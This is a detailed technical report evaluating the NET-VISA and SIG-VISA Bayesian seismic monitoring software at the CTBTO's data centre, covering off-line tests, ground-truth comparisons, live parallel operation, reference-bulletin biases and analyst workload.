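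Speed was also an open question, because the week of data took 4.5 days to process on a single processor core. That is fast enough in quiet periods but leaves little room for a busy one. Only the IDC could find out, through its own tests, whether the new list would save analysts time.

### SIG-VISA, the planned second stage

SIG-VISA models the recorded waveform itself, so it does not need station processing to detect the signals first. Moore and Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, describe the signal at a station as

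signal = Σ (envelope × modulation) + noise

where the sum runs over all the waves arriving at that moment. The envelope is the overall shape of a wave's strength. It rises in a straight line and then decays, and five numbers describe it: arrival time, rise time, amplitude and two rates of decay. The modulation is the detailed wiggle inside the envelope. For the first 20 seconds of each wave, the model describes it with 220 coefficients.

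Those coefficients make the method more sensitive. Waves from two nearby events pass through the same rock, so they arrive at a station with similar wiggles. SIG-VISA learns the pattern from past events using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places tend to give similar results. It can then detect a new event from a weak signal, sometimes at a single station. Seismologists already matched waveforms in this way, but their methods could not find events in places with no recorded history. In those places, SIG-VISA uses the general envelope shapes and the arrival times at several stations. It searches for events with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that adds, removes, splits and merges candidate events.

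The published test covered two weeks in the western United States, starting 12 hours after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Wells, Nevada, on 21 February 2008. The reference events came from regional catalogues and a detailed study of the aftershocks, and a match had to be within 2 degrees and 50 seconds of a reference event.

| Bulletin | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SEL3 (GA) | 6.4 | 51 |
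| NET-VISA | 7.3 | 54.7 |
| LEB (analysts) | 9 | Nearly 100 |
| SIG-VISA, at GA's precision | 19.3 | 51 |
| SIG-VISA, most sensitive setting | 33 | 14 |

SIG-VISA found three times as many events as GA at the same precision, with a quarter of the average location error. NET-VISA did only slightly better than GA. Most of the reference events were so small that station processing probably did not detect them at enough stations.

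An aftershock sequence is close to ideal for a method that recognises repeated signals, so Moore and Russell also tested SIG-VISA on 24 events from January to March 2008 that had no known earlier event within 50 kilometres. At GA's precision, SIG-VISA found six of them, the same number as GA. At that setting, it therefore did no better or worse than GA in the case that matters most for monitoring the treaty, an explosion somewhere new. At its most sensitive setting, SIG-VISA found six events that all the other IMS-based bulletins had missed, but it also reported many more false ones.

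The paper gives the training period as January to December 2008, which would include the two test weeks. This may be a misprint, because the paper describes the first six hours of aftershocks as an addition to that year's data. If the dates are correct, the reported gains are too high.

SIG-VISA needed 840 processor cores for 48 hours to process the two weeks of data for one region. Per week of data, that is nearly 200 times the computing NET-VISA had needed in 2010 for the whole globe. Moore and Russell expected to extend the system to global data, but in early 2020 SIG-VISA was still a proof-of-concept research project. The next steps that Le Bras and colleagues had listed in 2019 all concerned NET-VISA, as did WGB's 2025 decision. SIG-VISA appears never to have gone into operation at the IDC.

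## How did the IDC test NET-VISA off-line against analysts' bulletins?

The Berkeley group's results came from one week of 2009, and the developers did the scoring. From 2012 to 2017 the IDC made its own comparisons, first over three months and then over a full year, and analysts reviewed a sample of the output. NET-VISA found more events than GA every time. The size of the difference is harder to determine because most of the comparisons used a reference bulletin that analysts had built from GA's list.

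### Three months of 2012 and a day of aftershocks

For three months from 11 June 2012, the IDC ran both programs on the same detections in near real time, but did not use NET-VISA's list for the bulletin it sends to states. It also ran NET-VISA on archived data from 27.5 hours around the Tohoku earthquake off Japan in March 2011. Nearby aftershocks were five times as frequent as seismic events normally are worldwide. The percentages here are based on counts that Arora and colleagues published.

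| | GA, 2012 | NET-VISA, 2012 | GA, Tohoku | NET-VISA, Tohoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events on the automatic list | 12,458 | 13,575 | 1,208 | 876 |
| REB events matched | 5,921 of 7,898 | 6,814 of 7,898 | 747 of 1,078 | 862 of 1,078 |
| Overlap (%) | 75.0 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Inconsistency (%) | 52.5 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 1.6 |

The IDC used different scoring rules from the Berkeley group. It compared NET-VISA's events with the REB instead of the LEB, and counted two events as a match if they were up to 18 degrees (2,000 kilometres) and 120 seconds apart and shared at least two of the detections used to determine an event's time. The shared detections make an accidental match unlikely, but the rule still gives full credit for an event placed in the wrong country. That is reasonable if an analyst will relocate the event anyway, but much less so if a state reads the automatic list before anyone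 has corrected it.

In the three months of 2012, GA missed 1,977 REB events and NET-VISA missed 1,084, or 45 percent fewer. The Berkeley group had reported a reduction of about 60 percent. Part of the difference comes from 340 REB events that neither program could match, because station processing had not picked two usable detections for them. Without those events, the reduction is 55 percent.

NET-VISA's list was also longer, by 1,117 events. It matched 893 more REB events than GA's list and had about 224 more events that matched nothing, so the analysts would have gained roughly four real events for each additional false one. When the IDC later chose how many days of past data NET-VISA should learn from, it counted a false event as one tenth as bad as a missed one. By that measure, GA's errors in 2012 were equivalent to about 2,630 missed events and NET-VISA's to about 1,760, a third less.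 The ten-to-one ratio is a judgement, but NET-VISA would have the lower total as long as a missed event counts for more than a quarter of a false one.

In the Tohoku test, NET-VISA missed one REB event in five, but surprisingly few of its own events, 14 of 876, had no match in the REB. Arora and colleagues suggested that most of the aftershocks were large enough for many primary stations to detect them, so they easily met the REB's requirements. That can't be the whole explanation, because GA processed the same aftershocks and 461 of its events had no match. NET-VISA's separate class for coda detections may have helped, since the tails of large earthquakes' signals produce many of them.

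NET-VISA could keep up in normal periods with six processor cores, but the IDC used 160 for the Tohoku data, and some half-hour blocks still took more than half an hour to process.

### The analysts' review of 27 hours

IDC analysts reviewed NET-VISA's event list alongside SEL3 for a small part of the 2012 period (26 hours according to Arora and colleagues, 27 according to a later account). In agreement with the counts, they found that NET-VISA missed fewer events than SEL3 and that the events it formed were more complete, with more stations attached to each.

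The second finding matters because overlap does not measure it. An automatic event counts as a match whether it has three correct detections or twelve, but if it has only three, an analyst has to find the other nine by hand. Arora and colleagues had already seen this difference in the 2009 data, where many of the detections NET-VISA added were first-arriving P waves, the most useful for locating an event.

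The sample was very small. The REB had about 86 events a day in those three months, so 27 hours would contain fewer than a hundred. At the error rates in the table, GA would have missed about 24 of them and NET-VISA about 13. Experienced analysts can see what kind of errors a program makes from a sample this size, but it is too small to measure how often the program makes them, and a day is too short to show the effects of seasons or station failures.

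### A simulation of the whole of 2013

The next test covered a full year and reproduced the IDC's whole sequence of automatic lists. Le Bras and colleagues date this work to 2015–2017. The IDC ran NET-VISA on archived data from 2013 to build the equivalent of SEL1 from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The simulation then requested auxiliary recordings for the events in the first two lists, ran station processing on those recordings, and built a final list to compare with SEL3.

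The simulation was more realistic than the earlier comparisons. In 2009 and 2012, NET-VISA had used the same detections as GA, including those from auxiliary recordings that GA's events had triggered. This time, NET-VISA's own early events determined which auxiliary recordings to request, so poor early lists would have made its final list worse.

The analysts' LEB for 2013 contained 42,782 events. Both automatic lists were too long, with 54,327 events in GA's SEL3 and 62,487 in NET-VISA's final list. Even if each method had found every LEB event, 19,705 of NET-VISA's events (nearly a third) and 11,545 of GA's (about a fifth) would not have been in the LEB.

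The IDC calculated overlap and inconsistency with the REB for each month. NET-VISA had higher overlap and lower inconsistency than GA, although its list was 15 percent longer. Inconsistency falls only if the number of matches grows faster than the list, so NET-VISA must have matched over 15 percent more events than GA across the year. If GA matched 75 percent of the REB, as it had in 2012, NET-VISA matched more than 86 percent.

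The year also included North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013, which NET-VISA found. Nearly all the other events were earthquakes, so the comparison measured the program's performance on earthquakes precisely but provided only one more example of a nuclear test.

According to Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), experts from member states took part in the off-line testing, so people outside the IDC and the development team also examined the results.

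### Ten percent more matches, forty percent fewer misses

The best-known summary of the tests comes from Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017), in *NET-VISA, a Bayesian method next-generation automatic association software*. They wrote that NET-VISA raised the rate of matches with analyst-reviewed events by 10 percent, which lowered the percentage of missed events by 40 percent. The two figures describe the same improvement, but they are consistent only for a particular initial match rate.

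Let m be the share of reference events that GA misses. If "10 percent" means ten percentage points, NET-VISA misses m − 0.10. A reduction of 40 percent means that it misses 0.6m. So

m − 0.10 = 0.6m, which gives m = 0.25.

On this reading, GA misses 25 percent of the events and NET-VISA misses 15 percent, so overlap rises from 75 to 85 percent. GA also missed 25 percent in the 2012 evaluation, which fits this reading well.

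The "10 percent" could also be a relative increase, meaning that NET-VISA matched 1.1 times as many events as GA. Then 1.1 × (1 − m) = 1 − 0.6m, so m is 20 percent. This reading fits the other tests less well, because NET-VISA matched 15 percent more events than GA in 2012 and more than that in the 2013 simulation.

The 40 percent figure depends heavily on GA's own miss rate. A gain of ten percentage points would halve the misses if GA had missed 20 percent of events, but would remove only a third if GA had missed 30 percent. GA's miss rate varies with the period, the reference bulletin and the matching rule, so the same program could produce any of these figures.

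### Why the reference bulletin is not neutral

All these percentages depend on taking the REB or the LEB as correct. But these bulletins were not independent of either program, because the analysts built both bulletins by correcting SEL3, which is GA's output, and NET-VISA learned much of its model from the LEB.

An event that GA, Scanner and the analysts all miss is absent from the bulletin, so it does not count as a miss for GA, and it counts as a false event for NET-VISA if NET-VISA finds it. Suppose 100 real events occur, of which GA finds 70 and NET-VISA 85. Scanner and the analysts recover 20 of the 30 that GA missed, so the bulletin has 90 events. GA then scores 70 out of 90, or 78 percent. If NET-VISA found 6 of the 10 events missing from the bulletin, it scores 79 out of 90, or 88 percent, and has 6 apparent false events. Both scores are higher than the true detection rates of 70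 and 85 percent, and the gap between them is 10 points instead of 15.

The analysts' habits mostly help GA too. An analyst needs much stronger evidence to build an event from nothing than to keep a doubtful one already on SEL3, so some doubtful events probably survive only because GA proposed them. If such an event is false and NET-VISA correctly leaves it out, it still counts as a match for GA and a miss for NET-VISA. Analysts are also likely to keep many of the detections that GA attached to an event, which makes it easier for GA to satisfy the IDC's rule about shared detections.

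The REB's weight requirement lowers NET-VISA's score in another way. Real events that NET-VISA starts from auxiliary stations may lack the weight the REB requires, in which case they count as inconsistencies. GA forms fewer such events, so the requirement lowers its score less.

Training on the LEB gives NET-VISA an advantage, because the program will tend to form events like those analysts have accepted, and the IDC scores it against those same events. GA has no such training. Some of NET-VISA's lead could therefore come from imitating the analysts, whether or not they were right.

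Training may also make NET-VISA worse in a way that the comparison does not show. A small event usually enters the LEB only if enough stations happened to detect it, so detection probabilities estimated from LEB events will be too high for small events in general. NET-VISA may then reject other small events because too few stations detected them. Those events are often missing from the REB too, in which case the comparison does not count them as misses.

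Most of these effects make NET-VISA's lead look smaller than it is, and only the training clearly makes it look larger. In a 2019 talk, Bondár, Arora and Le Bras described the LEB as biased towards SEL3. They thought many automatic events outside the LEB could be real, and expected the LEB to be quite different if analysts started from NET-VISA's list and used better travel-time predictions. But they said many of the events that NET-VISA had built solely from two or three infrasound detections appeared to be fake.

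No one has measured how large the biases are. The most direct way to measure them would be the side-by-side trial with two analysts that Le Bras and colleagues proposed in 2011. Using another organization's bulletin as the reference only partly reduces the problem. In the 2019 talk, Bondár, Arora and Le Bras used the global catalogue of the US National Earthquake Information Center, but noted that it contains fewer small events and also uses IMS data.

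### The check against 292 ground-truth events

A ground-truth event is one whose existence and location are known independently of the bulletin under test. The International Seismological Centre keeps a list of events it considers located to within 5 kilometres, usually because a dense local network recorded them. The list had 292 events for 2013, the year of the simulation. Le Bras and colleagues counted how many of them appeared in each bulletin, allowing differences of up to 2 minutes in time and 5 degrees each in latitude and longitude.

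| Bulletin | Ground-truth events found | Average location error (km) | Average error for the 93 events in all three bulletins (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | 135 | 98 | 90 |
| LEB (analysts) | 126 | 21 | 19 |
| SEL3 (GA) | 99 | 81 | 75 |
| None of the three | 144 | – | – |

NET-VISA found 36 more events than GA, a difference far too large to be due to chance. SEL3 had only six events that were not in all three bulletins, so NET-VISA found at least 42 − 6 = 36 that GA missed, while GA found at most six that NET-VISA missed. This is the best off-line evidence that NET-VISA forms more real events, because the list was compiled without GA.

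NET-VISA also found nine more events than the analysts had saved, but this evidence is weaker. The two bulletins differed on between 23 and 35 events, so a lead of nine could easily be chance. Still, 22 of the ground-truth events were in an automatic list but not in the LEB. At most six of those were in SEL3, so at least 16 were real events that only NET-VISA had found and that scoring against the LEB would have counted as false.

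An earlier version of the test gave a similar result. Bondár, Le Bras and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of NET-VISA association and location performance using Ground Truth events*, used the same 292 events and the same limits on time and distance, and also checked by hand whether the matched events had detections in common. They found 129 events in NET-VISA's list, 125 in the LEB and 98 in SEL3. They reported these as 91, 88 and 69 percent, using as the denominator the 142 events that appeared in at least one bulletin. The shares of all 292 events are 44, 43 and 34 percent. Bondár and colleagues described the unmatched events as small and local or regional. Many were probably too weak for the IMS to detect at enough stations, so the low percentages reflect the limits of the network more than those of either program.

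The matching rule is loose enough to accept an event more than 500 kilometres from the true location, and a longer list has more chances of an accidental match. In normal conditions, accidental matches should be rare. If NET-VISA's 62,487 events were spread evenly over the Earth and the year, fewer than one of the 292 ground-truth events would match by accident, and ten times that density would produce only two or three. The risk is much higher during an aftershock sequence, because a different aftershock may occur within two minutes at nearly the same place. Bondár and colleagues found five NET-VISA events that matched just two ground-truth events, and two SEL3 events that matched a single one. Their check by hand gave similar totals, which suggests that false matches were too rare to explain NET-VISA's lead.

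NET-VISA located events less accurately than GA, with an average error of 98 kilometres compared with 81. It was also less accurate on the 93 events that all three bulletins contained, by 90 kilometres to 75, so the difference was not simply due to its additional events being harder to locate. These averages leave out the worst errors, because an event outside the matching limits counts as missed. In the 2017 version, NET-VISA's median error was 45 kilometres, compared with 10 for the LEB. NET-VISA also understated its uncertainty. The ellipse it drew around each location should have contained the true location 90 percent of the time, but Bondár and colleagues found that it did so far less often.

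NET-VISA did estimate depths and origin times better than GA, and it made fewer extreme location errors. GA tended to place shallow events deep in the Earth, a serious mistake in test-ban monitoring because great depth is a good reason to rule out an explosion. Part of NET-VISA's location problem may have been fixable, because it did not yet use regional travel-time corrections when it grouped detections. Bondár and colleagues expected those corrections to change which detections it accepted.

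The ground-truth list is incomplete, so an automatic event missing from it may be real, and the test cannot measure false events. The list also over-represents places with dense local networks, such as California, Japan and parts of the Mediterranean, and contains few events from the open ocean or from remote regions without earthquakes. By about 2020, NET-VISA took its map of likely event locations from the International Seismological Centre's own catalogue. If the version in the 2013 simulation already did so, the program had an advantage in the places where the ground-truth events occurred, but it would not have had that advantage in detecting a small explosion in an unexpected place.

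## What happened when NET-VISA ran alongside the old software?

In July 2017 the IDC began running NET-VISA every day on live data, while GA continued to produce the official lists. NET-VISA's list, VSEL3, came out at the same time as GA's SEL3. The off-line tests had compared lists of events, but daily use could also show whether analysts working to a deadline would accept the events that only NET-VISA had found.

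### Why the IDC added before it replaced

Several teams at the IDC depend on network processing, and GA had detected every nuclear test that North Korea announced from 2006 onwards. If its replacement produced better earthquake lists but missed the next nuclear test, the improvement would not have made up for the failure.

The IDC could avoid that risk by using NET-VISA as a supplement, because the program's main advantage was finding events that GA missed. If NET-VISA failed, analysts would lose only those additional events. In their 2019 talk, Le Bras and colleagues showed the whole process as eight stages, from a conference presentation through a prototype, off-line testing and expert evaluation to operations. The stage just before operations was a testbed, a near-copy of the working system.

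Under this cautious arrangement, analysts worked from GA's version of any event that both programs found, even if NET-VISA had linked the event to more stations. The IDC therefore gained NET-VISA's additional events but not its improvements to events that GA also found.

### The NET-VISA button and its two trials

The analysts' software got a new "NET-VISA button". After an analyst finishes reviewing SEL3 and presses the button, the software displays the VSEL3 events that the analyst has not yet seen, one by one. The analyst corrects and saves each event or rejects it.

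Before the button went into daily use, two analysts tried it on the testbed with days of data that the IDC had already processed.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Days of data | 3 | 5 |
| Starting bulletin | The complete LEB | The LEB without the events that came from Scanner |
| Events NET-VISA proposed | 116 | 177 |
| Saved in the LEB | 42 (36%) | 75 (42%) |
| Of these, good enough for the REB | 6 | 33 |

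In the first trial, NET-VISA got credit only for events that GA, Scanner and the analysts had all missed, which made the test hard. Its 42 successes in three days show that the finished bulletin had been leaving out real events that the network had detected. The second trial simulated a possible working order in which analysts would use the button before Scanner, so NET-VISA could also get credit for events that Scanner would have supplied later.

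The daily rates differ less than the totals suggest. The analysts saved 14 events a day in the first trial and 15 in the second, but the number good enough for the REB rose from 2 a day to 6.6. Scanner had apparently been catching many of the better-recorded events already, and most of the events NET-VISA added to a finished bulletin were small ones that stayed in the LEB. The data cover only eight days, with different days in each trial, so they can't support a much stronger conclusion.

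The IDC's own rule is that one missed event is as bad as ten false ones. In the first trial, the analysts rejected 74 proposals. That is slightly more than the 60 wasted inspections that six extra REB events justify, but far fewer than the 420 that 42 extra LEB events justify, so whether the extra events were worth the effort depends on which bulletin is counted. In the second trial they were worth it by either count, because 33 REB events justify 330 wasted inspections and the analysts made 102. Neither trial had a control, though, and analysts who go over a finished day a second time would probably find a few new events whatever list prompted them.

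### From two analysts to the whole team

From July 2017, two analysts used the button on live data, mainly to look for faults in the software. At first, VSEL3 used data only from the primary seismic stations, and Le Bras and colleagues note that its events did not yet go into the REB. All analysts began using it with the data for 1 January 2018. After SEL3, they received the proposals from Scanner and NET-VISA together, instead of following the order of the second trial.

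In June 2018 the IDC extended VSEL3 to all three waveform technologies. From then on it used the same detections as SEL3, including those from the auxiliary seismic stations.

Auxiliary stations had a large effect in some places. Over the following 15 months, VSEL3 had 1.16 times as many events as SEL3 worldwide, but 2.16 times as many in a rectangle around Greece, Turkey and the eastern Mediterranean (3,188 compared with 1,478). An auxiliary station on Crete contributed 5,050 detections to VSEL3's events there but only 331 to SEL3's, and NET-VISA, unlike GA, can start an event from such a station. The rectangle covers about 0.4 percent of the Earth's surface, yet by a rough estimate it accounted for one-seventh of VSEL3's worldwide excess over SEL3. Analysts confirmed at least some of these events, but many could never reach the REB because auxiliary stations add no weight.

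### Tracing where an event came from

Once analysts were saving events from several sources, the IDC wanted to know how many REB events came from each. Every event in its database has two identifiers. The origin identifier belongs to one estimate of the time and place, so it changes when an analyst relocates the event, while the event identifier stays the same. An event that began in VSEL3 therefore keeps its event identifier in the REB, however much the analyst has corrected it. For Scanner, the system also saves the detections the tool used to build its proposal. Any event that cannot be traced to SEL3, VSEL3 or Scanner counts as the analyst's own.

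The IDC applied this method to the REB events of January to August 2019 and sorted them by magnitude. A noticeable share of the events came from VSEL3. SEL3 matched about 70 percent of REB events in roughly the same period, so the other three sources together must have supplied roughly 30 percent.

Provenance shows who or what proposed an event first, not who else could have found it. If an analyst working through SEL3 notices a strong unexplained signal and builds an event from it, the analyst gets the credit, even if the event was already in VSEL3. This understates NET-VISA's contribution. But NET-VISA also gets credit for some events that would have reached the REB without it, because Scanner would have proposed them.

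### Thirteen months of live figures

Analysts never see most of VSEL3, so provenance cannot be used to compare the two complete lists. The IDC instead matched events by the detections they shared, using nearly the same rule as in the 2012 evaluation.

From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's bulletin, VSEL3, overlapped with the REB by 86.36 percent on average, compared with 69.75 percent for the old software's SEL3. VSEL3's inconsistency was also lower, at 52.54 percent compared with 55.90 percent. NET-VISA had also done better on both measures off-line.

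Converting the IDC's average percentages into numbers of events shows how long the lists are. The IDC did not publish these counts, and the calculation assumes that each automatic event matches at most one REB event and vice versa. For every 1,000 REB events, VSEL3 matches about 864. These matches make up 47.46 percent of its list, so the list has about 1,820 events (864 / 0.4746), of which about 956 match no REB event.

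| Per 1,000 REB events | SEL3 (GA) | VSEL3 (NET-VISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Events on the automatic list | 1,582 | 1,820 |
| REB events missed | 303 | 136 |
| Automatic events without a match | 884 | 956 |

On these figures, VSEL3 is 15 percent longer than SEL3. The IDC's direct count was 16 percent, so the assumption cannot be far wrong. NET-VISA misses 55 percent fewer events than GA but produces 8 percent more unmatched events. Its inconsistency is lower only because it is measured as a share of a longer list.

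Some of the unmatched events are real. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Review of NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, a poster from Australia's national geoscience agency, report that 26 percent of LEB events did not reach the REB in 2022. At that rate, for every 1,000 REB events there are about 350 others that analysts judged real but too weakly recorded for the REB. Even if VSEL3 contained all 350, about 600 of its 956 unmatched events would remain unexplained, a third of the list. The same calculation for SEL3 leaves about 530, also a third.

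### Does review become cheaper?

The IDC had chosen 60 days of training data because, of the lengths it tried, 60 days gave the lowest total under the ten-to-one rule. On the live figures, the same rule gives totals of 391 (303 + 88) for GA and 232 (136 + 96) for NET-VISA, which is about 40 percent lower. The result doesn't depend much on the exact ratio, because NET-VISA has the lower total unless one false event counts for more than 2.3 missed ones, and nobody at the IDC seems to think it should.

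This total measures how bad the errors are, not how long the analysts work. IDC staff also inferred from the higher overlap and lower inconsistency that review would take less work, but that claim is less well supported. For every 1,000 REB events, analysts who started from VSEL3 would have 72 more unmatched events to deal with, but 166 more real events would already be on the list. Whether this saves time depends on what would have happened to those 166 events otherwise.

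Suppose an analyst needs 3 minutes to reject a false event, 6 minutes to correct a real one already on the list and 10 minutes to build one from loose detections. (These times are invented, and all 72 extra events count as false.) If the analysts would have built all 166 events anyway, VSEL3 saves them 166 × 4 − 72 × 3 = 448 minutes, or about seven and a half hours. If they would have found only 60, VSEL3 adds about ten hours to their work. They save 240 minutes on those 60 events but spend 216 minutes rejecting false events and 636 minutes correcting the 106 real ones they would have missed. In this second case, VSEL3 makes the bulletin better, but the bulletin takes longer to produce.

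NET-VISA almost certainly added work when it ran as a supplement, because analysts still reviewed all of SEL3 first. IDC analysts who studied its effects also reported a higher workload, which they attributed to the number of real events it supplied. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues recommended in a 2023 poster, *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, that GA and NET-VISA swap roles, partly because this could reduce the time analysts spend scanning.

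NET-VISA might save analysts more time by building events more accurately than by producing fewer false ones. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025) counted the corrections that analysts made to detections at those stations while reviewing SEL3 in 2023. Analysts added 73,937 phases to events, removed 30,603, renamed 117,034, re-timed 115,695 and remeasured the direction or slowness of 79,835. Just over half of these changes were additions, removals and renamings, which correct network processing. A program that attaches more of the right detections and can change their labels ought to reduce them. The rest correct station processing, which NET-VISA does not change. The published evaluations count events and phases rather than analysts' hours, so they don't show how much time, if any, NET-VISA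 saves.

### When the reference contains NET-VISA's own events

In the off-line tests, the reference bulletin favoured GA because analysts had built it from SEL3. The live comparison has a second bias, which favours NET-VISA. From January 2018, analysts added events from VSEL3 to the bulletin, and each one that reached the REB counted as a match for NET-VISA. It usually also counted as a miss for GA, because the button shows only events that the analyst has not already seen in SEL3.

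NET-VISA's overlap hardly changed between the 2012 evaluation (86.3 percent) and 2018–19 (86.4 percent). GA's fell from 75 to about 70 percent, which accounts for the whole increase in NET-VISA's lead, from 11 points to 17, although GA itself had barely changed. If NET-VISA's proposals made the reference bulletin 4.6 percent longer, roughly what a later study found for the LEB, that alone would reduce GA's overlap from 75 to 75 / 1.046 = 71.7 percent. On this estimate, the added events explain about three of the five points GA lost. Changes in the station network and in the earthquakes themselves could explain the rest.

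Those three points may reflect a real difference. If the added events are real, GA had been missing them all along, and comparisons with the old reference bulletin overstated its performance. But analysts find it easier to keep a doubtful event than to build one, which now helps NET-VISA as it has always helped GA. NET-VISA also learns from the LEB every week, so it learns partly from events it proposed itself.

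The IDC could partly correct for this by using the event identifiers to remove every REB event that came from VSEL3, then calculating both overlaps again. This would understate NET-VISA's performance, since Scanner or an analyst would have found some of those events without it. The published comparison probably overstates its performance, so the true difference should lie between the two results.

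### Did the bulletins grow?

The analysts' bulletins became longer after NET-VISA arrived. In *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA*, Qorbani, Ali and colleagues (2022) compared three periods of 1,200 days each, two before January 2018 and one after. The last period ran to April 2021 and left out the first two weeks of January 2018, when a long aftershock sequence could have distorted the counts. The LEB had 4.6 percent more events after the change, and the number of scanned events (those that analysts added after the SEL3 review) rose by 17.9 percent. They report an increase of seven events a day in the LEB, although 4.6 percent of the published total comes to about six.

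In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes can look like effects of the software. The network grew over these years, and with more stations, analysts can save more small events. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that the share of LEB events that do not reach the REB rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 26 percent in 2022. This rise, which began long before NET-VISA, tracked the number of contributing stations.

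However, a larger network should also have made SEL3 longer, and SEL3 became slightly shorter after 2018, which Ali and colleagues attribute to fewer earthquakes. Scanned events increased over the same period, which fits the new source of proposals better than network growth. NET-VISA therefore probably caused most of the increase, though the figure of 4.6 percent is less exact than it looks.

The gain is also smaller than the first trial had suggested. In that trial, two analysts found 14 additional LEB events a day to add to a bulletin that was already complete. Live use added at most half as many. Analysts with a bulletin to finish may have been stricter than analysts testing a new tool, and three days is a small sample.

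In the same data, VSEL3 listed many more events above magnitude 4 at depths of 100 to 300 kilometres than SEL3 did. The LEB showed no matching increase, so the analysts must have moved or rejected many of them. This is hard to reconcile with the check against ground-truth events from 2013, in which GA, rather than NET-VISA, tended to place shallow events too deep.

### What a supplement could not show

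Throughout this period, GA's early lists still determined which auxiliary recordings the IDC requested. If GA missed an event in the first hours, the IDC did not request recordings of it from nearby auxiliary stations, so NET-VISA lacked data that its own early lists might have obtained. When GA did find an event, NET-VISA received the recordings even if it would have failed to form the event from the primary stations alone. The live overlap of 86 percent could therefore be too low or too high as a forecast of how NET-VISA would perform on its own.

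Running NET-VISA as a supplement also did not show what would happen without GA. Some of the 136 REB events per 1,000 that VSEL3 missed were on SEL3, and analysts picked them up there. If NET-VISA replaced GA, finding those events would depend on Scanner or an alert analyst. The overlap figures do not show how many there were. In the ground-truth test, NET-VISA's list missed at most 6 of SEL3's 99 events. If the same proportion held in live use, analysts would lose an automatic starting point for about 40 REB events per 1,000 and gain one for more than 200 others. The exchange looks favourable, but these figures cannot show whether the 40 would include the kind of event that the treaty bans.

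Live use did not help answer that question either, because no nuclear test took place between January 2018 and the end of the 1,200-day evaluation. Le Bras and colleagues had planned to use synthetic cases instead, such as an explosion during a large aftershock sequence and close to it, or one where the network is least sensitive.

### The full-pipeline tests

To test how NET-VISA would perform without GA, the IDC had to let it produce all three lists and request its own auxiliary data. The IDC could do this only off-line, on archived recordings. The 2013 simulation had done this, but with a version of NET-VISA that was several years old by the time all analysts were using VSEL3.

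*Simulation of operational results of NET-VISA on a three-month historical data set* (2021), a poster that Le Bras presented, describes a new run with the December 2020 version of NET-VISA. The data covered August to October 2016, including North Korea's announced nuclear test in September. The IDC intended to give the results to experts from member states, who had already commented on data processed with earlier versions. Le Bras credited these exchanges with much of the program's improvement.

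Nikolova and Spiliopoulos reviewed VSEL3's results in operations and a full-pipeline test from 2021, probably this one. They agreed that NET-VISA performed better than GA, but found that it forms events under fewer constraints and that some of its events do not meet the IDC's event definition criteria, which set a minimum weight. When they applied those criteria to NET-VISA's output, its performance fell by 5 percent.

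If that means five percentage points of overlap, the live figure of 86 percent would fall to 81, still well above GA's 70. NET-VISA would keep about 12 points of its 17-point lead, so looser rules rather than better inference would account for a good part of the lead, though not most of it. The criteria date from an international monitoring trial in the 1990s and were meant to limit the load on analysts and computers. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos thought the IDC now had enough experience to revise them, and did not conclude that it should simply impose them on NET-VISA.

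At the same conference, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) presented tests of a newer version that ran the full pipeline and included event screening criteria (*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*). They used a human analyst's review to judge its performance. An analyst can credit the software with a real event that is missing from every bulletin, which automatic matching cannot do.

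The version that member states accepted in 2025 also differs from the one behind the live figures in that it uses what CTBTO calls long-term priors, so its probabilities no longer change every week. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues explain in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that these priors come from about ten years of data. The old training software held all its data in memory and could handle only about three months, so they rewrote it to store the data on disk.

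They compared the two versions over eight weeks, from 13 May to 8 July, with the LEB as the reference. Overlap rose from 77.0 to 78.0 percent. Both values are lower than the live figures, partly because the LEB contains many small events that the REB leaves out. Mismatch, a combined error measure in which a missed event again counts about ten times as much as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228.

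Both changes are small, and eight weeks cover only one season. The improvement may also have come with more false events. If mismatch is a weighted average of the share of events missed and the inconsistency, the published values imply that inconsistency rose from about 26 to 31 percent. For every 1,000 LEB events, NET-VISA would then have found ten more real ones and produced roughly 70 more false ones, which is still a slight gain under the ten-to-one rule.

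## What objections were raised, and how well were they answered?

NET-VISA found more earthquakes than GA in every comparison, but the treaty bans explosions, and a state may want to check for itself how the IDC reached a result. CTBTO staff recorded doubts about tests in places without earthquakes, about the weekly retraining, and about a region where NET-VISA listed twice as many events as GA. They also acknowledged their reluctance to disturb a working system.

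### Would NET-VISA miss a test where earthquakes are rare?

NET-VISA's score for each event includes a prior for location, so an event in an area with few earthquakes needs stronger evidence than the same event in an earthquake zone. IDC staff report that someone asked during the evaluation whether the program could detect events in areas with no earlier seismicity.

They replied that no place has zero probability, because Arora and colleagues had spread 0.1 percent of the probability evenly over the globe. The IDC also argued that location hardly matters for a well-recorded event. In its simulation of 2013, North Korea's nuclear test of that February scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, where an event needs more than 0. The location term contributed −12.7 to that score, and it ranged from −4.4 to −23.8 among all the events NET-VISA formed for that year. Moving the test to the least favourable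 of those places would have lowered its score by only 11.1 points.

This is a good answer for large explosions, but small ones start with much lower scores. In *Exploiting Bayesian inference priors to form synthetic waveform events*, Kushida and Le Bras used NET-VISA's model to score events that GA had formed around the North Korean test site, including ten weak aftershocks. Nine of these scored between 2.4 and 37.4 after the software removed detections that made no physical sense. The tenth scored −26.0, apparently because GA had merged two separate events. The table shows the effect of subtracting the same 11.1 points from each score.

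| Event at the North Korean site | Score | Score at the least favourable place |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 test, as NET-VISA formed it | 821.5 | 810.4 |
| 2006 test, as GA formed it | 92.1 | 81.0 |
| Highest-scoring aftershock | 37.4 | 26.3 |
| Median of the nine aftershocks | 10.2 | −0.9 |
| Lowest-scoring of the nine | 2.4 | −8.7 |

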